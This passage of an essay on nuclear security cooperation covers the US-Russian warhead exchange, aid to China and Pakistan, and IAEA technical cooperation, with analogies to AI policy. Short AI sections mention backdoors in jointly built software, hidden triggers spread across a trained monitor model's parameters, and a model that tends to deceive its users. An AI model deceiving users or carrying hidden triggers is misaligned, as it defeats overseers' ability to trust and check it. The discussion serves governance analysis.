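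The timing of Russia's rearmament supports Nunn-Lugar's defenders. Russia's large rearmament program began around 2010, when oil revenue had refilled the budget and American aid was small by comparison. But Russian spending on nuclear weapons was secret, so neither side could settle the argument with figures.

Fungibility also applies to people. A weapons institute that survives on foreign contracts keeps its staff, who can go on working on weapons. Roger Hagengruber started the American side of the work at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. He says he wanted to help Russian scientists keep "their institutions, jobs, and scientific pursuits." Yuri Barmakov, who ran Sandia's Moscow counterpart, VNIIA, remembers that even modest contracts were a great help at the time. Neither man saw keeping the institutes alive as a defect. Washington feared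 that Russian weapons laboratories would go bankrupt, and preventing that meant helping them stay in operation.

### From a shared test to a formal agreement

To discuss the warhead itself, and not just the fences and blankets that go around it, the two sides needed the kind of trust that Ding writes about. Several participants trace that trust to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured the force of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to show that they could verify a limit on the size of tests.

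One method used a cable buried near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing gave the force of the explosion. But the cable could also pick up an electromagnetic pulse from the bomb, which might carry information about the design. Evgeny Avrorin of the Soviet laboratory at Snezhinsk says in the roundtable that his side at first found it hard to state this worry without disclosing something secret. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the pulse, which the measurement did not need. Avrorin considers the trust gained from such work the experiment's most important result, because the work taught both sides how to operate at the edge of what was classified.

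Avrorin's colleague Rodion Voznyuk thought at the time that the experiment was a one-off event whose importance would wane. Further meetings sustained the trust it had built, starting with visits between the laboratories' directors in 1992. That summer and autumn, engineers from both countries worked on a container to protect warhead parts in an accident. In December, a Russian delegation at Los Alamos asked on the sidelines for a talk about taking warheads apart safely.

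Paul White of Los Alamos passed the request to Washington and heard nothing for months. Sandia got the State Department's permission to hold seminars and went ahead with $1 million of its own funds. In July 1993 six Americans arrived at an institute in Yekaterinburg, where about thirty Russian specialists were waiting. One of the Russians greeted them at the top of the stairs with a shout of "Colleagues!" By the end of September the laboratories had 40 small projects under way, worth a total of $500,000. The two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement in December 1994.

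The doubt about Ding's theory is that close contact might only carry out what governments have already decided. Here the scientists were ahead of their governments for about a year, and White says the laboratories "rather forced the issue." But they were never far ahead, since Russia's atomic energy minister had backed the contacts from the start and the White House was moving in the same direction.

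One working group covered safety in dismantling warheads, a second covered the protection of warheads in storage and transport, and a third covered emergencies and the handling of sensitive information. Vorontsova describes three categories of information: some they could not exchange under any condition, some could pass only between American and Russian specialists, and the rest could be shared freely. She counts the procedures for keeping these categories separate among the program's achievements.

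A workshop at Sarov in June 2000 shows how useful an exchange could be. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* recalls a Russian engineer telling the audience that nuclear weapons stink when taken apart, a piece of tacit knowledge. The Americans described using a solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, to dissolve explosive stuck to other parts inside a warhead, because prying it loose is dangerous. The Russian specialists said on the spot that the United States had given them a gift. The technique makes old weapons safer to dismantle and is of little use in designing new ones.

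### Monitoring warheads without American code

The most ambitious project concerned devices that watch a stored warhead and report on its condition. Russia had an obvious reason to refuse such a device from the United States, which might hide something in it. Bucknall and colleagues raise the same fear about backdoors in software that AI rivals build together. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA and others describe in the roundtable how the two sides got around it:

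1. Russian weapons institutes and Russian companies designed their own system, the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System (AMIS). It monitored a warhead inside its container. Sandia meanwhile developed an American system, called T-1.
2. The laboratories swapped. VNIIA tested the American system in Moscow, and Sandia tested the Russian one. The tests showed that both worked and that they did much the same job.
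3. VNIIA and Sandia ran experiments with AMIS under the conditions of storage and road transport, and the commanders of the 12th Main Directorate learned the results.
4. With the directorate's support, a follow-on project named TOBOS (a Russian abbreviation for technologies that keep dangerous systems safe) moved AMIS out of the laboratory. Military specialists tried versions for storage, trucks and trains at a Defense Ministry research center in St. Petersburg.
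5. After TOBOS ended, work began on installing some of the tested technology at Defense Ministry facilities.

So the system that the Russian military tried out was Russian from the start. American engineers contributed money, a comparison model and a second opinion, none of which required Russia to run American code near a warhead. Sviridov doesn't say how many sites the last step involved, so it is unclear how far the technology spread.

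The 12th Main Directorate tracked Russia's warheads on paper. Each warhead traveled with a "passport" that recorded everything anyone did to it, and storage sites faxed their data to headquarters. A full audit took two to three weeks. In 1995, according to the Stimson Center, an American team demonstrated a computerized inventory in Moscow with a dummy database. The directorate became interested in a computerized version, but it would run on software from Oracle, an American company.

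The Americans offered two safeguards. Oracle let Russian experts read its source code in a sealed room at its California headquarters, without electronic devices, pens or paper. The United States also paid for shielding in the walls of the server rooms, so that nobody outside, including American spies, could pick up signals from the machines. Russian technicians then x-rayed the hardware. The network eventually covered 42 sites and cost about $115 million, and the directorate reported that it could audit every warhead in the system within a couple of hours.

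Inspection is the weaker form of reassurance, since an expert reading millions of lines of code can miss something. But it works for a recipient who can't build the system alone, whereas TOBOS needed a partner with engineers nearly as good as Sandia's.

### What each side gained besides safety

American officials worried that their help would add to Russia's capabilities, and they set some limits. They had meant the inventory system only for warheads headed for dismantling. When Russia also wanted it in storage bunkers at missile bases, the Pentagon first required extensive analysis to make sure it would not help Russia manage warheads on deployed missiles. The final assurance came from the Russian Defense Ministry, and the Americans could verify little of it. They built the system's control center in Moscow and were not allowed inside once it was finished.

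The United States also withheld modern high-speed computers, which can simulate nuclear explosions. Russian officials had left a meeting with the American energy secretary believing they would get them, but the State and Commerce departments blocked the transfer. According to Jerry Freedman, a Sandia engineer then working in Washington, this remained a sore point for years.

Washington also wanted Russia's weapons scientists to stay good at their jobs. A 1996 directive from President Clinton aimed to keep the people responsible for both countries' stockpiles competent. One reason was the planned ban on nuclear tests, which Russia would find easier to accept if it trusted its weapons to work without testing. But Steve Andreasen, who worked on these issues at the National Security Council, says in the roundtable that the directive was not aimed only at the ban, and that both countries wanted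 safe and secure stockpiles anyway. Lev Ryabev, then a senior official in Russia's atomic energy ministry, says joint work in physics and computing gave no practical solutions for warheads but had a "positive impact" on the scientists who maintained them. The Clinton administration thought this support served American interests, though a critic could call it vertical proliferation, or at least help in maintaining an arsenal.

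The United States, as the donor, also learned from the program. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for tracking warheads under a future treaty, drawing on what Americans learned about routine procedures at Russian warhead sites between 1995 and 2013. That knowledge is useful for arms control, but the fact that Americans gained it suggests that the Russian officers who wanted to put up their own fences had some reason to be suspicious.

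### How the cooperation ended

The warhead exchange declined long before relations between the two governments broke down. When they renewed it in 2000, they widened its scope with a deliberately ambiguous phrase about cooperation on dismantling warheads. New money arrived, and laboratories that had never worked on weapons joined. The work shifted from keeping warheads safe to proving to the other side that a warhead was gone, which is an arms control question and requires more revealing measurements. Robert Huelskamp of Sandia thinks the program "came apart" because it lost its focus on safety and security. The laboratories ran dozens of projects on the new topic, but neither government has used the results.

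Legal and budget problems helped end the exchange. Voznyuk recalls that in 2003 politicians told the Russian laboratories not to sign new contracts. The agreement expired in 2005, and disputes over liability and intellectual property then delayed any replacement. Sandia had no new projects by 2006 and had finished the last of the old ones by 2009, though Ding treats the case as ending in 2007. Hagengruber blames his own government for wasting money and blames companies for exploiting the Russians, which he says encouraged Russia's security service to take a harder line.

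The wider Nunn-Lugar agreement with Russia expired in 2013. After the crisis over Ukraine began in February 2014, both governments stopped their weapons scientists from meeting, even at conferences. According to Hecker, Washington was still willing to cooperate on security but not on science and nuclear energy, which were what Moscow wanted, and Moscow had lost interest in American help with its own sites. Each government treated the cooperation the other wanted as a favor. Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made a revival very unlikely.

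Little is known about whether the upgrades have lasted, because the Americans who could have checked them lost their access and Russia does not publish reports on how it guards its warheads. Sensors and servers from the early 2000s would need replacing by now. Russia has had the money to do that for most of the years since, and it has a strong reason to know where its warheads are. Its reason to keep spending on civilian stores of nuclear material is less obvious, since the threat there is a thief who would probably sell the material abroad. In a Stimson Center account, a former leader of the inventory work expresses confidence that Russia can still track its warheads in real time, but that is an inference from what the system could do when the Americans left.

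### How far the Russian case fits AI

Much of Nunn-Lugar has no counterpart in AI. It cut up submarines and filled in silos, and those silos stay destroyed even if a later president opposes the program. Deleting an AI model achieves far less if anyone has kept a copy. The inventory system can detect a stolen warhead because it is missing from its bunker, but a thief can steal a model's weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place.

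Russia was also already a nuclear equal. Vorontsova says early contacts reassured her side that neither country had a critical advantage in its designs. Russia had been building warheads for forty years, so it could learn to monitor them without learning to build better ones. An AI company several months behind the leader, however, may receive tests and methods that cover abilities its own models do not yet have. The Russian laboratories were also close to bankruptcy, which made them unusually willing to let foreigners in. The leading AI developers in China and the United States are not in such financial trouble.

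The procedure is the part of the warhead exchange that transfers best to AI. Two AI developers could each build a tool for detecting theft or monitoring a running model, let the other side test it, and use only their own, as Sandia and VNIIA did with their warhead monitors. Where one side has to rely on the other's software, a sealed room like the one in California could work, but inspecting AI code carries a further risk because the code itself may be valuable. An engineer who spent a week reading a rival's testing code might go home with ideas for training a stronger model, whereas a Russian officer who memorized a few pages of Oracle's database software posed no danger to the United States.

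## China and Pakistan: guards and fences shared, warhead locks withheld

The United States helped Russia's weapons laboratories with devices that sat right beside the warhead. China's laboratories asked for similar help from the early 1980s, and American officials considered giving it to Pakistan after its 1998 nuclear tests. The United States gave both countries only the outer layers of protection, such as accounting methods, fences, sensors and training. This compromise would appeal to a cautious donor because it offers some safety abroad without giving away designs.

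### China asks for locks

In 1982 Harold Agnew, who had left Los Alamos to run a nuclear company, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links (warhead locks), according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Agnew took the request to Washington, where Department of Energy officials refused it, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

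The legal argument was weak in China's case. Article I of the treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. But the treaty counts any country that tested a weapon before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. China did so in 1964, so the ban on assistance did not cover it. American secrecy law was a firmer obstacle. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times report that the Clinton administration again declined to share the locks in the early 1990s, this time for fear of revealing too much about American weapons.

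China's warheads had problems that a lock would not have solved. Hecker and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that Chinese designers had focused on reliability and left safety to strict procedures. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear yield if the explosive goes off by accident at any single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* reports that American visitors found their hosts did not regard terrorism as a threat and relied on "politically reliable" guards to prevent theft.

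One-point safety depends on how the explosive and the nuclear core fit together. Explaining how to achieve it therefore reveals part of how to design a warhead, a much bigger disclosure than describing a combination lock.

These subjects were harder to keep apart because Chinese specialists traditionally used one word, *anquan*, for both safety (preventing accidents) and security (keeping out thieves and unauthorized users). A request for help with *anquan* could mean a better fence or a redesigned warhead. The Russian word *bezopasnost* has the same ambiguity, but the Russian and American laboratories had years of joint work to sort out what they meant. This fits Ding's argument about the value of close technical contact.

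### Nine trips and a demonstration

Contact with China's weapons scientists was not rare, but much of the information flowed one way, to the United States. Danny Stillman, who led the intelligence division at Los Alamos until 1992, made nine trips to China between 1990 and 1999 and saw nearly all of its nuclear weapons facilities. In *Declaration of Danny B. Stillman* (2001), a sworn statement for a lawsuit over his manuscript about the trips, he says he traveled privately and was never an intelligence agent. But after each trip he told an American government agency what he had seen. Of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in June 1990, Hecker counts only two as full weapons scientists. The Chinese knew that the other three, including Stillman, worked in intelligence analysis.

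Stillman believed the hosts let the visitors in because they wanted Americans to know what China had achieved, which would make sense for a country that relies on its weapons to deter attack. The visitors collected information about the depth and geology of the test tunnels, and Pan writes in the Foreign Service Journal that this later helped the United States estimate the force of Chinese tests more precisely. When a Chinese delegation asked in 1994 to see the Nevada test site in return, the Department of Energy refused.

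Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, wanted a program like the one he was building with Russia. His Chinese hosts gave him a list of eight possible subjects. Only one was about protecting nuclear material, and others included lasers, shock waves and computational physics. Hecker recommended starting with basic science, because he thought it was the best way to build trust, and then moving on to subjects such as warhead safety, in which the Chinese had also shown interest. The State Department instead limited the program to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it.

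There was good reason for caution, because joint research on shock waves might have contributed to vertical proliferation. In October 1994, while Hecker's team was spending a week at China's weapons academy in Mianyang, the academy carried out a nuclear test without telling its guests. Hecker cites the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who says the test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads and so helped prepare the way for multiple-warhead missiles. The hosts had told the Americans that China needed a few more tests to make its weapons safer. That was partly true, because a test in July 1996 did involve insensitive explosives, but the same series of tests also produced smaller and lighter warheads.

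The program that Washington approved carried much less of this risk. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The high point was a week in June 1998 when specialists from both countries demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. Such a system uses barriers and sensors to keep intruders out, rules about who may handle material, and measurements to check that none is missing. For example, an instrument can estimate the amount of plutonium in a sealed container from the radiation passing through its walls. This helps a manager catch an employee who steals a few grams at a time, but it doesn't help anyone design a lighter warhead.

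### The Cox report

The program ended because of a spying scandal. In 1998 a House committee under Christopher Cox began to investigate American satellite companies that had used Chinese rockets. That October it extended the inquiry to the nuclear weapons laboratories, because an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had information on seven American warheads, including details of the W88, which submarines carry. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons. It thought the penetration of the laboratories "almost certainly continues today", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*.

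In March 1999 The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors had him held in solitary confinement but never charged him with giving anything to China. By September 2000 most of the charges they did bring looked likely to collapse. *Shanghaied in Los Alamos* (Cirincione, 2000) listed ten of the most questionable statements made against him. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious but says no one has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

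In 1999, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed China's suspected espionage for the director of central intelligence. By Hecker's account, it concluded that China had obtained classified information by spying, including at least basic design information on several modern American warheads. The information had probably saved Chinese designers time by showing them which approaches to concentrate on, much as negative guidance helped the French. But the panel thought the designers had more likely used it in their own designs than copied American ones, and it saw no effect yet on China's deployed weapons.

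Scholars at Stanford were harsher about the Cox report. They found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions, and complained that readers could not tell how much China had learned from spying and how much from published sources. Zhang's recent history of Chinese testing supports the Jeremiah panel's view that the designs were largely China's own. Hecker agrees, though he adds that no one can tell from the public record how much the stolen information helped.

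It is even harder to blame the laboratory program for the losses. The informant came forward in 1995, a year before the program's first workshop. Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s, some for months, so a leak could have happened before the program began, but no one has shown that one occurred on those visits. The Jeremiah panel advised against ending scientific contacts, which it thought could be useful for safety and for control over weapons. Congress and the agencies ignored that advice and discouraged contact, and Beijing broke off all dealings with the laboratories.

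### A quarrel over the word "beneficial"

By late 2003 relations had improved, and both sets of scientists wanted to resume working together. Qian Shaojun, the general in charge of China's weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American agency responsible for the weapons laboratories, could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not "beneficial", because they believed the Cox report. Qian insisted on both. Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, told Hecker that the report had also humiliated China's weapons pioneers. Many Chinese people believed its claims, and even the pioneers' friends and relatives seemed to think they had succeeded by theft.

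Civilian cooperation recovered, and before the 2008 Olympics the United States and China improved security at 11 Chinese facilities with radioactive material. They later opened a training center near Beijing. Hecker saw lax or nonexistent security at a civilian institute in 1994 and reports a dramatic improvement over some forty later visits. He believes the cooperation strengthened protection at all Chinese nuclear sites, including military ones, which could learn from the civilian institutes. But he admits that the Americans don't know how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it. There is therefore good evidence that the cooperation helped civilian sites, but little that it helped military ones.

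Hecker's account also gives critics of cooperation an argument. He thinks Chinese scientists were more interested in how American laboratories train people, organize research and check computer codes against experiments than in the details of any particular American warhead, which would soon be out of date. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines. If he is right, Chinese scientists could have acquired valuable tacit knowledge on friendly visits without anyone breaking a rule. But a few workshops on guarding plutonium cannot have added much, because China had much richer sources of this knowledge, including the many scientists who returned from American universities and the published descriptions of the American program.

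China has expanded its arsenal to perhaps 600 warheads, mostly in the past decade. That was long after the exchange, so the growth is weak evidence that the exchange caused it. Ending the exchange did not prevent the growth, and it removed one of the few ways the United States could learn about China's weapons complex.

China had another partner despite the American refusal. Chinese and Russian weapons institutes began working together in 1992 and, according to Hecker, still do, mostly on weapons-relevant science rather than on safety and security. His team thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with locks. If so, the United States kept its secrets but lost the chance to influence how China used the technology. Rivalry between the United States and China has now derailed even official work on civilian nuclear security, though experts from the two countries met near Beijing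 in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit.

### Fences for Pakistan

With Pakistan, the main fear was theft. American officials debated sharing protective technology with the country after the nuclear tests of 1998 and again after the September 11, 2001, attacks, when Pakistan became a partner in the war in neighboring Afghanistan. Many government nuclear experts wanted to offer warhead locks because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the world's most vulnerable to terrorists.

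A secret program modeled on Nunn-Lugar followed, for which Washington provided more than $100 million between 2001 and 2007, according to the Stimson Center. It supplied equipment such as fences, sensors and radiation detectors. It also trained Pakistani staff in the United States and paid for a training center in Pakistan, which was still far from ready in late 2007, according to Reuters' *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms*. The New York Times held back its story about the program for three years at the Bush administration's request, as its reporter David Sanger discussed in NPR's *U.S. Helping Pakistan Guard Its Nuclear Arsenal* (2007).

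Pakistan would not tell the Americans where its warheads were or exactly how it used the equipment. *Holes Emerge in Secret US Shield of Pakistan Nukes* (Quinn, 2007) quotes one American official as saying, "You are never sure what you really accomplished." The secrecy was reasonable from Pakistan's point of view, because its officers worried that the United States might one day try to seize or disable the weapons, and a list of storage sites would help it do so. To check its aid, a donor often needs the same information that an attacker would need.

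Fences and intruder sensors, even if well used, would not have stopped the worst known leak from Pakistan's program, because an insider was responsible. A. Q. Khan, who for years ran the country's main uranium enrichment laboratory, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, much of it before the American aid began.

The security aid could have freed far less Pakistani money for bombs than the rest of American assistance. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* puts the security aid at about 1% of all American assistance to Pakistan over the same period, which implies total assistance of around $10 billion.

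The treaty was a more serious obstacle to sharing locks with Pakistan than with China. Pakistan first tested in 1998, so the treaty classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and State Department officials ruled that a transfer would be illegal under both the treaty and American law. Supporters of sharing could answer that a lock does not help a country make or acquire a weapon it already has. This answer is good for a simple lock on the outside of a weapon but weaker for a modern lock, because installing one requires work on the warhead itself.

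### The fear of a kill switch

Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off their weapons. They could take this seriously without evidence because a lock is designed to stop a weapon from working. Its maker could add a second code, or a fault that appears after a certain date, without changing how the lock behaves in ordinary use. Tests that confirm the right code opens the lock cannot easily rule out that something else could close it.

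A mistake would also have unusually severe consequences. A country acquires nuclear weapons mainly to deter enemies, who must believe the weapons work. If India came to think that the United States could disable Pakistan's weapons, those weapons would deter India less, whether or not the switch existed. A Pakistani commander who distrusted the locks might also keep a few weapons outside the system, leaving them without locks.

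Some American officials feared that sharing the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Pakistan might also pass on what it learned, perhaps including ways to defeat the locks.

Russia avoided most of these problems by designing its own warhead monitors and letting Sandia test them. A similar arrangement would have eased Pakistan's suspicion, since its engineers could have built a lock from general principles. Lewis recalls that a friend argued in a 1999 op-ed for declassifying basic information about the locks, which would have made building one easier. But Americans could not have checked the quality of such a lock without knowing about the Pakistani warhead. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have coded locks of their own, but outsiders have not been able to confirm how well these work.

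### Would locks have put the weapons on alert?

Some American analysts also objected that locks would make Pakistan feel freer to keep its weapons assembled and ready, as opponents had once argued about Soviet locks. Around 2001, most outside experts believed that Pakistan stored its warheads in parts, separate from the missiles and aircraft meant to carry them. This is a crude but effective safeguard, because a thief would have to steal from two places and a rogue officer would not have a complete weapon to fire.

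Supporters of sharing replied that Pakistan would assemble its weapons in a crisis anyway. Crises were not unusual. Pakistan fought India in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, and the two armies faced each other again in 2001 and 2002. Without locks, they argued, Pakistan would be moving usable weapons around the country when its officers were under the most strain.

An example with invented numbers helps show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that weapons kept in parts carry no risk of unauthorized use, that each week with assembled, unlocked weapons carries one unit of risk, and that Pakistan assembles its weapons for two weeks of crisis a year.

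| Lock | Weeks assembled | Units of risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.0 |
| Cuts risk by 90% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Cuts risk by 90% | 52 | 5.2 |
| Cuts risk by 99% | 52 | 0.52 |

With a 90% lock, the break-even point is 20 weeks. If Pakistan reacts by keeping its weapons assembled all year, the risk more than doubles, and the skeptics are right. A 99% lock lowers the risk even then. The donor can share a simple lock most easily, but that kind is also the most likely to raise the risk if the recipient relaxes. A much better lock would be worth sharing despite the recipient's reaction, but it requires knowledge of warheads that both sides want to keep secret.

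The table also treats every week as equally dangerous. If a week of crisis is more than about 2.8 times as dangerous as a quiet one, even the 90% lock lowers the yearly risk when the weapons stay assembled all year. This makes the supporters' reply stronger than it first appears, at least for unauthorized use. As in the Soviet case, the reply does not cover launches that leaders order, and India might put its own forces on alert in response.

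Pakistan's later record cannot settle the argument. Independent estimates put its arsenal at a few dozen warheads in 2001 and about 170 by the mid-2020s. In 2011 it first tested the Nasr, a short-range missile for use against advancing Indian troops. Many analysts expect that Pakistan would have to disperse these missiles early in a war. Both developments followed the American aid, but Pakistan attributes them to India's larger army and its plans for a rapid invasion. American locks cannot have caused them, because Pakistan never received any. At most, the Nasr suggests that withholding locks did not keep Pakistan from planning to have weapons ready for use sooner. Pakistan's own locks may have made those plans easier to accept, but too little is known about the locks to tell.

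### Condemn, strike or assist

Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, set out a general theory of when to help a new nuclear state. Their models have two players, the United States and a state that seeks nuclear weapons in defiance of international controls. The other state decides whether to arm and how far to go. The United States has three choices:

- It can condemn the program and uphold the controls, hoping to persuade the state to give up its weapons.
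- It can strike and try to destroy the program.
- It can assist, which means accepting that the state has nuclear weapons and helping to make them safer.

Controls on nuclear materials and technology keep down the number of nuclear states, but they also make it more likely that a determined state will end up with an unsafe arsenal. Feaver (2014) explains that such a state has to work in great secrecy and with very little testing.

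Feaver and Niou's main result is that the right choice depends on three factors. The first is what the United States values. They distinguish purists, who roughly put preventing proliferation first, from pragmatists, who will trade some of that goal for safer arsenals. The second is the other state's size, friendliness toward the United States and tolerance for risk. The third is how far that state's program has advanced: it may have no weapon yet, have weapons but not have deployed them, be deploying them, or have fully deployed them.

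The size of an arsenal affects whether a strike can work. If each warhead has a 5% chance of surviving an American attack, the chance that at least one survives is about 23% for a state with five warheads and about 92% for a state with fifty. As an arsenal grows and spreads out, striking becomes less realistic, and the choice narrows to condemning or assisting.

How much the United States gains from making another state's weapons safer depends on whether that state is hostile. If a friendly state's weapons are dangerous mainly because of accidents and theft, a lock removes much of the danger. An enemy's leaders might also use their weapons deliberately. Help that makes those weapons more dependable, or easier to keep ready, could increase that danger while reducing the risk of accidents and theft. This is most likely when the recipient has a high tolerance for risk.

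For a small enemy such as North Korea, Feaver and Niou use a signaling game, in which neither side is sure of the other's type and each tries to infer it from the other's actions. North Korea prefers that the United States never attack, and the United States prefers that North Korea never deploy weapons, regardless of the opponent's type. Each therefore has a reason to bluff, and North Korea might take an early offer of safety help as a sign that Washington has given up on both persuasion and force.

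The theory favors some assistance in both cases. China's arsenal was fully deployed, too large to attack and legal under the treaty, so a pragmatist had little to lose by helping. Pakistan in 2001 was a partner that had probably not fully deployed its weapons. Fences and training were a middle course between condemning and assisting, since they made theft harder without formally accepting Pakistan as a nuclear state. But even this help could lead another government to expect the same treatment if it built a bomb.

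### What fences would mean for AI

RAND makes a similar distinction for AI cooperation between the United States and China. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and concentrate on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. These are roughly the AI equivalent of fences, because they are useful to the recipient and unlikely to improve its models. Incident reporting has an advantage over the aid to Pakistan because it sends information back to the donor. But like fences, it doesn't change the technology, so a model that tends to deceive its users will still do so even if the company reports every incident.

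The fear of a kill switch may be stronger in AI than it was with warheads. Some AI safeguards are off switches, and a developer would be foolish to accept one from a rival without checking it. Engineers can read ordinary software line by line, as Russian experts did with Oracle's. A safeguard that is itself a trained model would be much harder to check, because a hidden trigger can be spread across millions of parameters. A recipient would do better to train its own monitor using a published method.

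The argument about readiness applies to a developer that protects a dangerous model by keeping it off the internet or not releasing it. Like storing a warhead in parts, these crude measures work without much skill. Given good monitoring tools, the developer could decide to give customers access to the model and let it act on its own. A donor would therefore need to ask which precautions the recipient already takes and which it would drop once it had the tools.

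## IAEA technical cooperation and the spread of nuclear weapons programs

The United States shared fences and training with China and Pakistan but withheld anything closely related to warheads. The IAEA shares much more nuclear technology. Its technical cooperation (TC) program gives member states training, equipment and advice for peaceful nuclear uses, including safety, cancer treatment and uranium mining. The program has run in enough countries for long enough that researchers can study its effects statistically, whereas the decisions about warhead locks were too few for that. Some researchers conclude that the program has encouraged states to seek nuclear weapons.

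### Peaceful help in return for a promise

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share peaceful nuclear technology with the rest of the world, an idea known as Atoms for Peace. The IAEA, founded four years later, took on much of the work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the idea into a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology and requires other parties to help where they can.

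Brown and Kaplow point out in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that TC is the most widely available form of this help. A country qualifies for TC by joining the IAEA, whether or not it has joined the treaty, so it can get the help without making the treaty's promise. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have received TC, according to an extract from an American audit in Iran Watch's *Report on Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009).

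Many recipients believe the IAEA owes them TC. The G-77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that speaks jointly with China at the IAEA, calls the transfer of nuclear technology the agency's main statutory function and opposes any conditions on it. The statute does contain one limit, which the IAEA repeats in its planning guidelines. The agency must ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help to further a military purpose.

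### What the money buys

In 2010 the program was worth $114 million and had 890 active projects, or about $128,000 per project. Spending in 2024 was €137.3 million, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). At the exchange rate the agency uses for its 2010 figures, the 2010 total is about €87 million, so the program grew by more than half, not adjusting for inflation.

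Recent project counts are harder to compare with the 890. *Agenda item 3* (2026), from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, gives 232 national and 56 regional projects active in Asia and the Pacific at the end of 2025. The 2026–27 program proposed 452 projects, according to the news service AllMind.

The 2024 money went to these fields:

| Field | € million | Share |
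|---|---|---|
| Health and nutrition | 41.6 | 30.3% |
| Food and agriculture | 28.2 | 20.5% |
| Nuclear knowledge development and management | 22.6 | 16.5% |
| Safety and security | 20.6 | 15.0% |
| Water and the environment | 9.7 | 7.1% |
| Industrial applications and radiation technology | 7.4 | 5.4% |
| Energy | 7.3 | 5.3% |

Most IAEA technical cooperation has little to do with bombs. Health projects supply equipment such as the radiotherapy machines sent to Kenya, Malawi and Niger. Some farm projects release insects sterilized by radiation to reduce pest breeding. Safety and security projects are the closest to safety know-how in the strict sense. They became one of the three largest fields of cooperation in 2025, according to the EU (2026).

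A little over half of the 2024 money went to equipment and the rest to people. Grossi's *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* lists 1,783 fellowships and scientific visits that year and more than 3,700 people on training courses. Technical cooperation therefore passes on tacit knowledge as well as equipment.

Critics worry most about help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel and deal with the fuel after use. The IAEA's accounts do not list this help separately. Energy, the category most likely to include it, received only about a twentieth of the money, but some of the relevant training may be counted under nuclear knowledge.

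### From request to approval

Governments choose the projects they want, and the IAEA's staff help to design them. The timetable for the 2026–27 program took almost two years:

1. In January 2024 the staff sent out guidelines. Each government had until the end of May to submit a list of proposed projects based on its development plans.
2. Governments turned the proposals into draft designs by the end of August, with work plans and measurable results.
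3. The staff finished a technical review by mid-January 2025 and carried out quality reviews in February and April.
4. Governments submitted final designs in May, and the staff cleared the whole program at the end of July.
5. The other member states received the program documents in October. A committee of members reviewed them in November, and the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit, approved the program the same month.

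Reviewers assess projects for relevance, coherence, ownership, sustainability, efficiency and effectiveness. A uranium project could do well on all six criteria and still help a weapons program, because they concern whether the project will work and the country will keep it going.

In 1977 the IAEA's board put special conditions on help with the most sensitive technologies: enriching uranium, separating plutonium from used fuel, handling plutonium, and producing heavy water (used in some reactors that make plutonium efficiently). The conditions do not cover the early steps of the fuel cycle, such as finding and mining uranium.

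When a project involves a radiation source, the 2026–27 guidelines also require the IAEA's safety department to first confirm that the country meets the main international requirements for radiation protection. The guidelines describe no equivalent check for weapons risk, although the inspection department may well carry one out under its own procedures.

### Screening by title

The United States pays for about a quarter of the IAEA's technical cooperation program and tries to screen the proposals itself. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Department of Energy and the national laboratories had reviewed 1,565 proposals for proliferation risk from 1998 through 2006. GAO found that the reviewers had only a title for 1,519 of them, or 97%. A title such as "improving laboratory analysis" could describe soil testing or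 the measurement of uranium, and even an expert could not tell which from the title alone.

Brown and Kaplow cite this figure as evidence of weak screening. They describe the proposals as flagged, which suggests that someone already suspected them, but GAO counted every proposal the laboratories reviewed. The figure therefore shows how little the reviewers knew about ordinary projects, not that they let through 1,519 suspicious ones.

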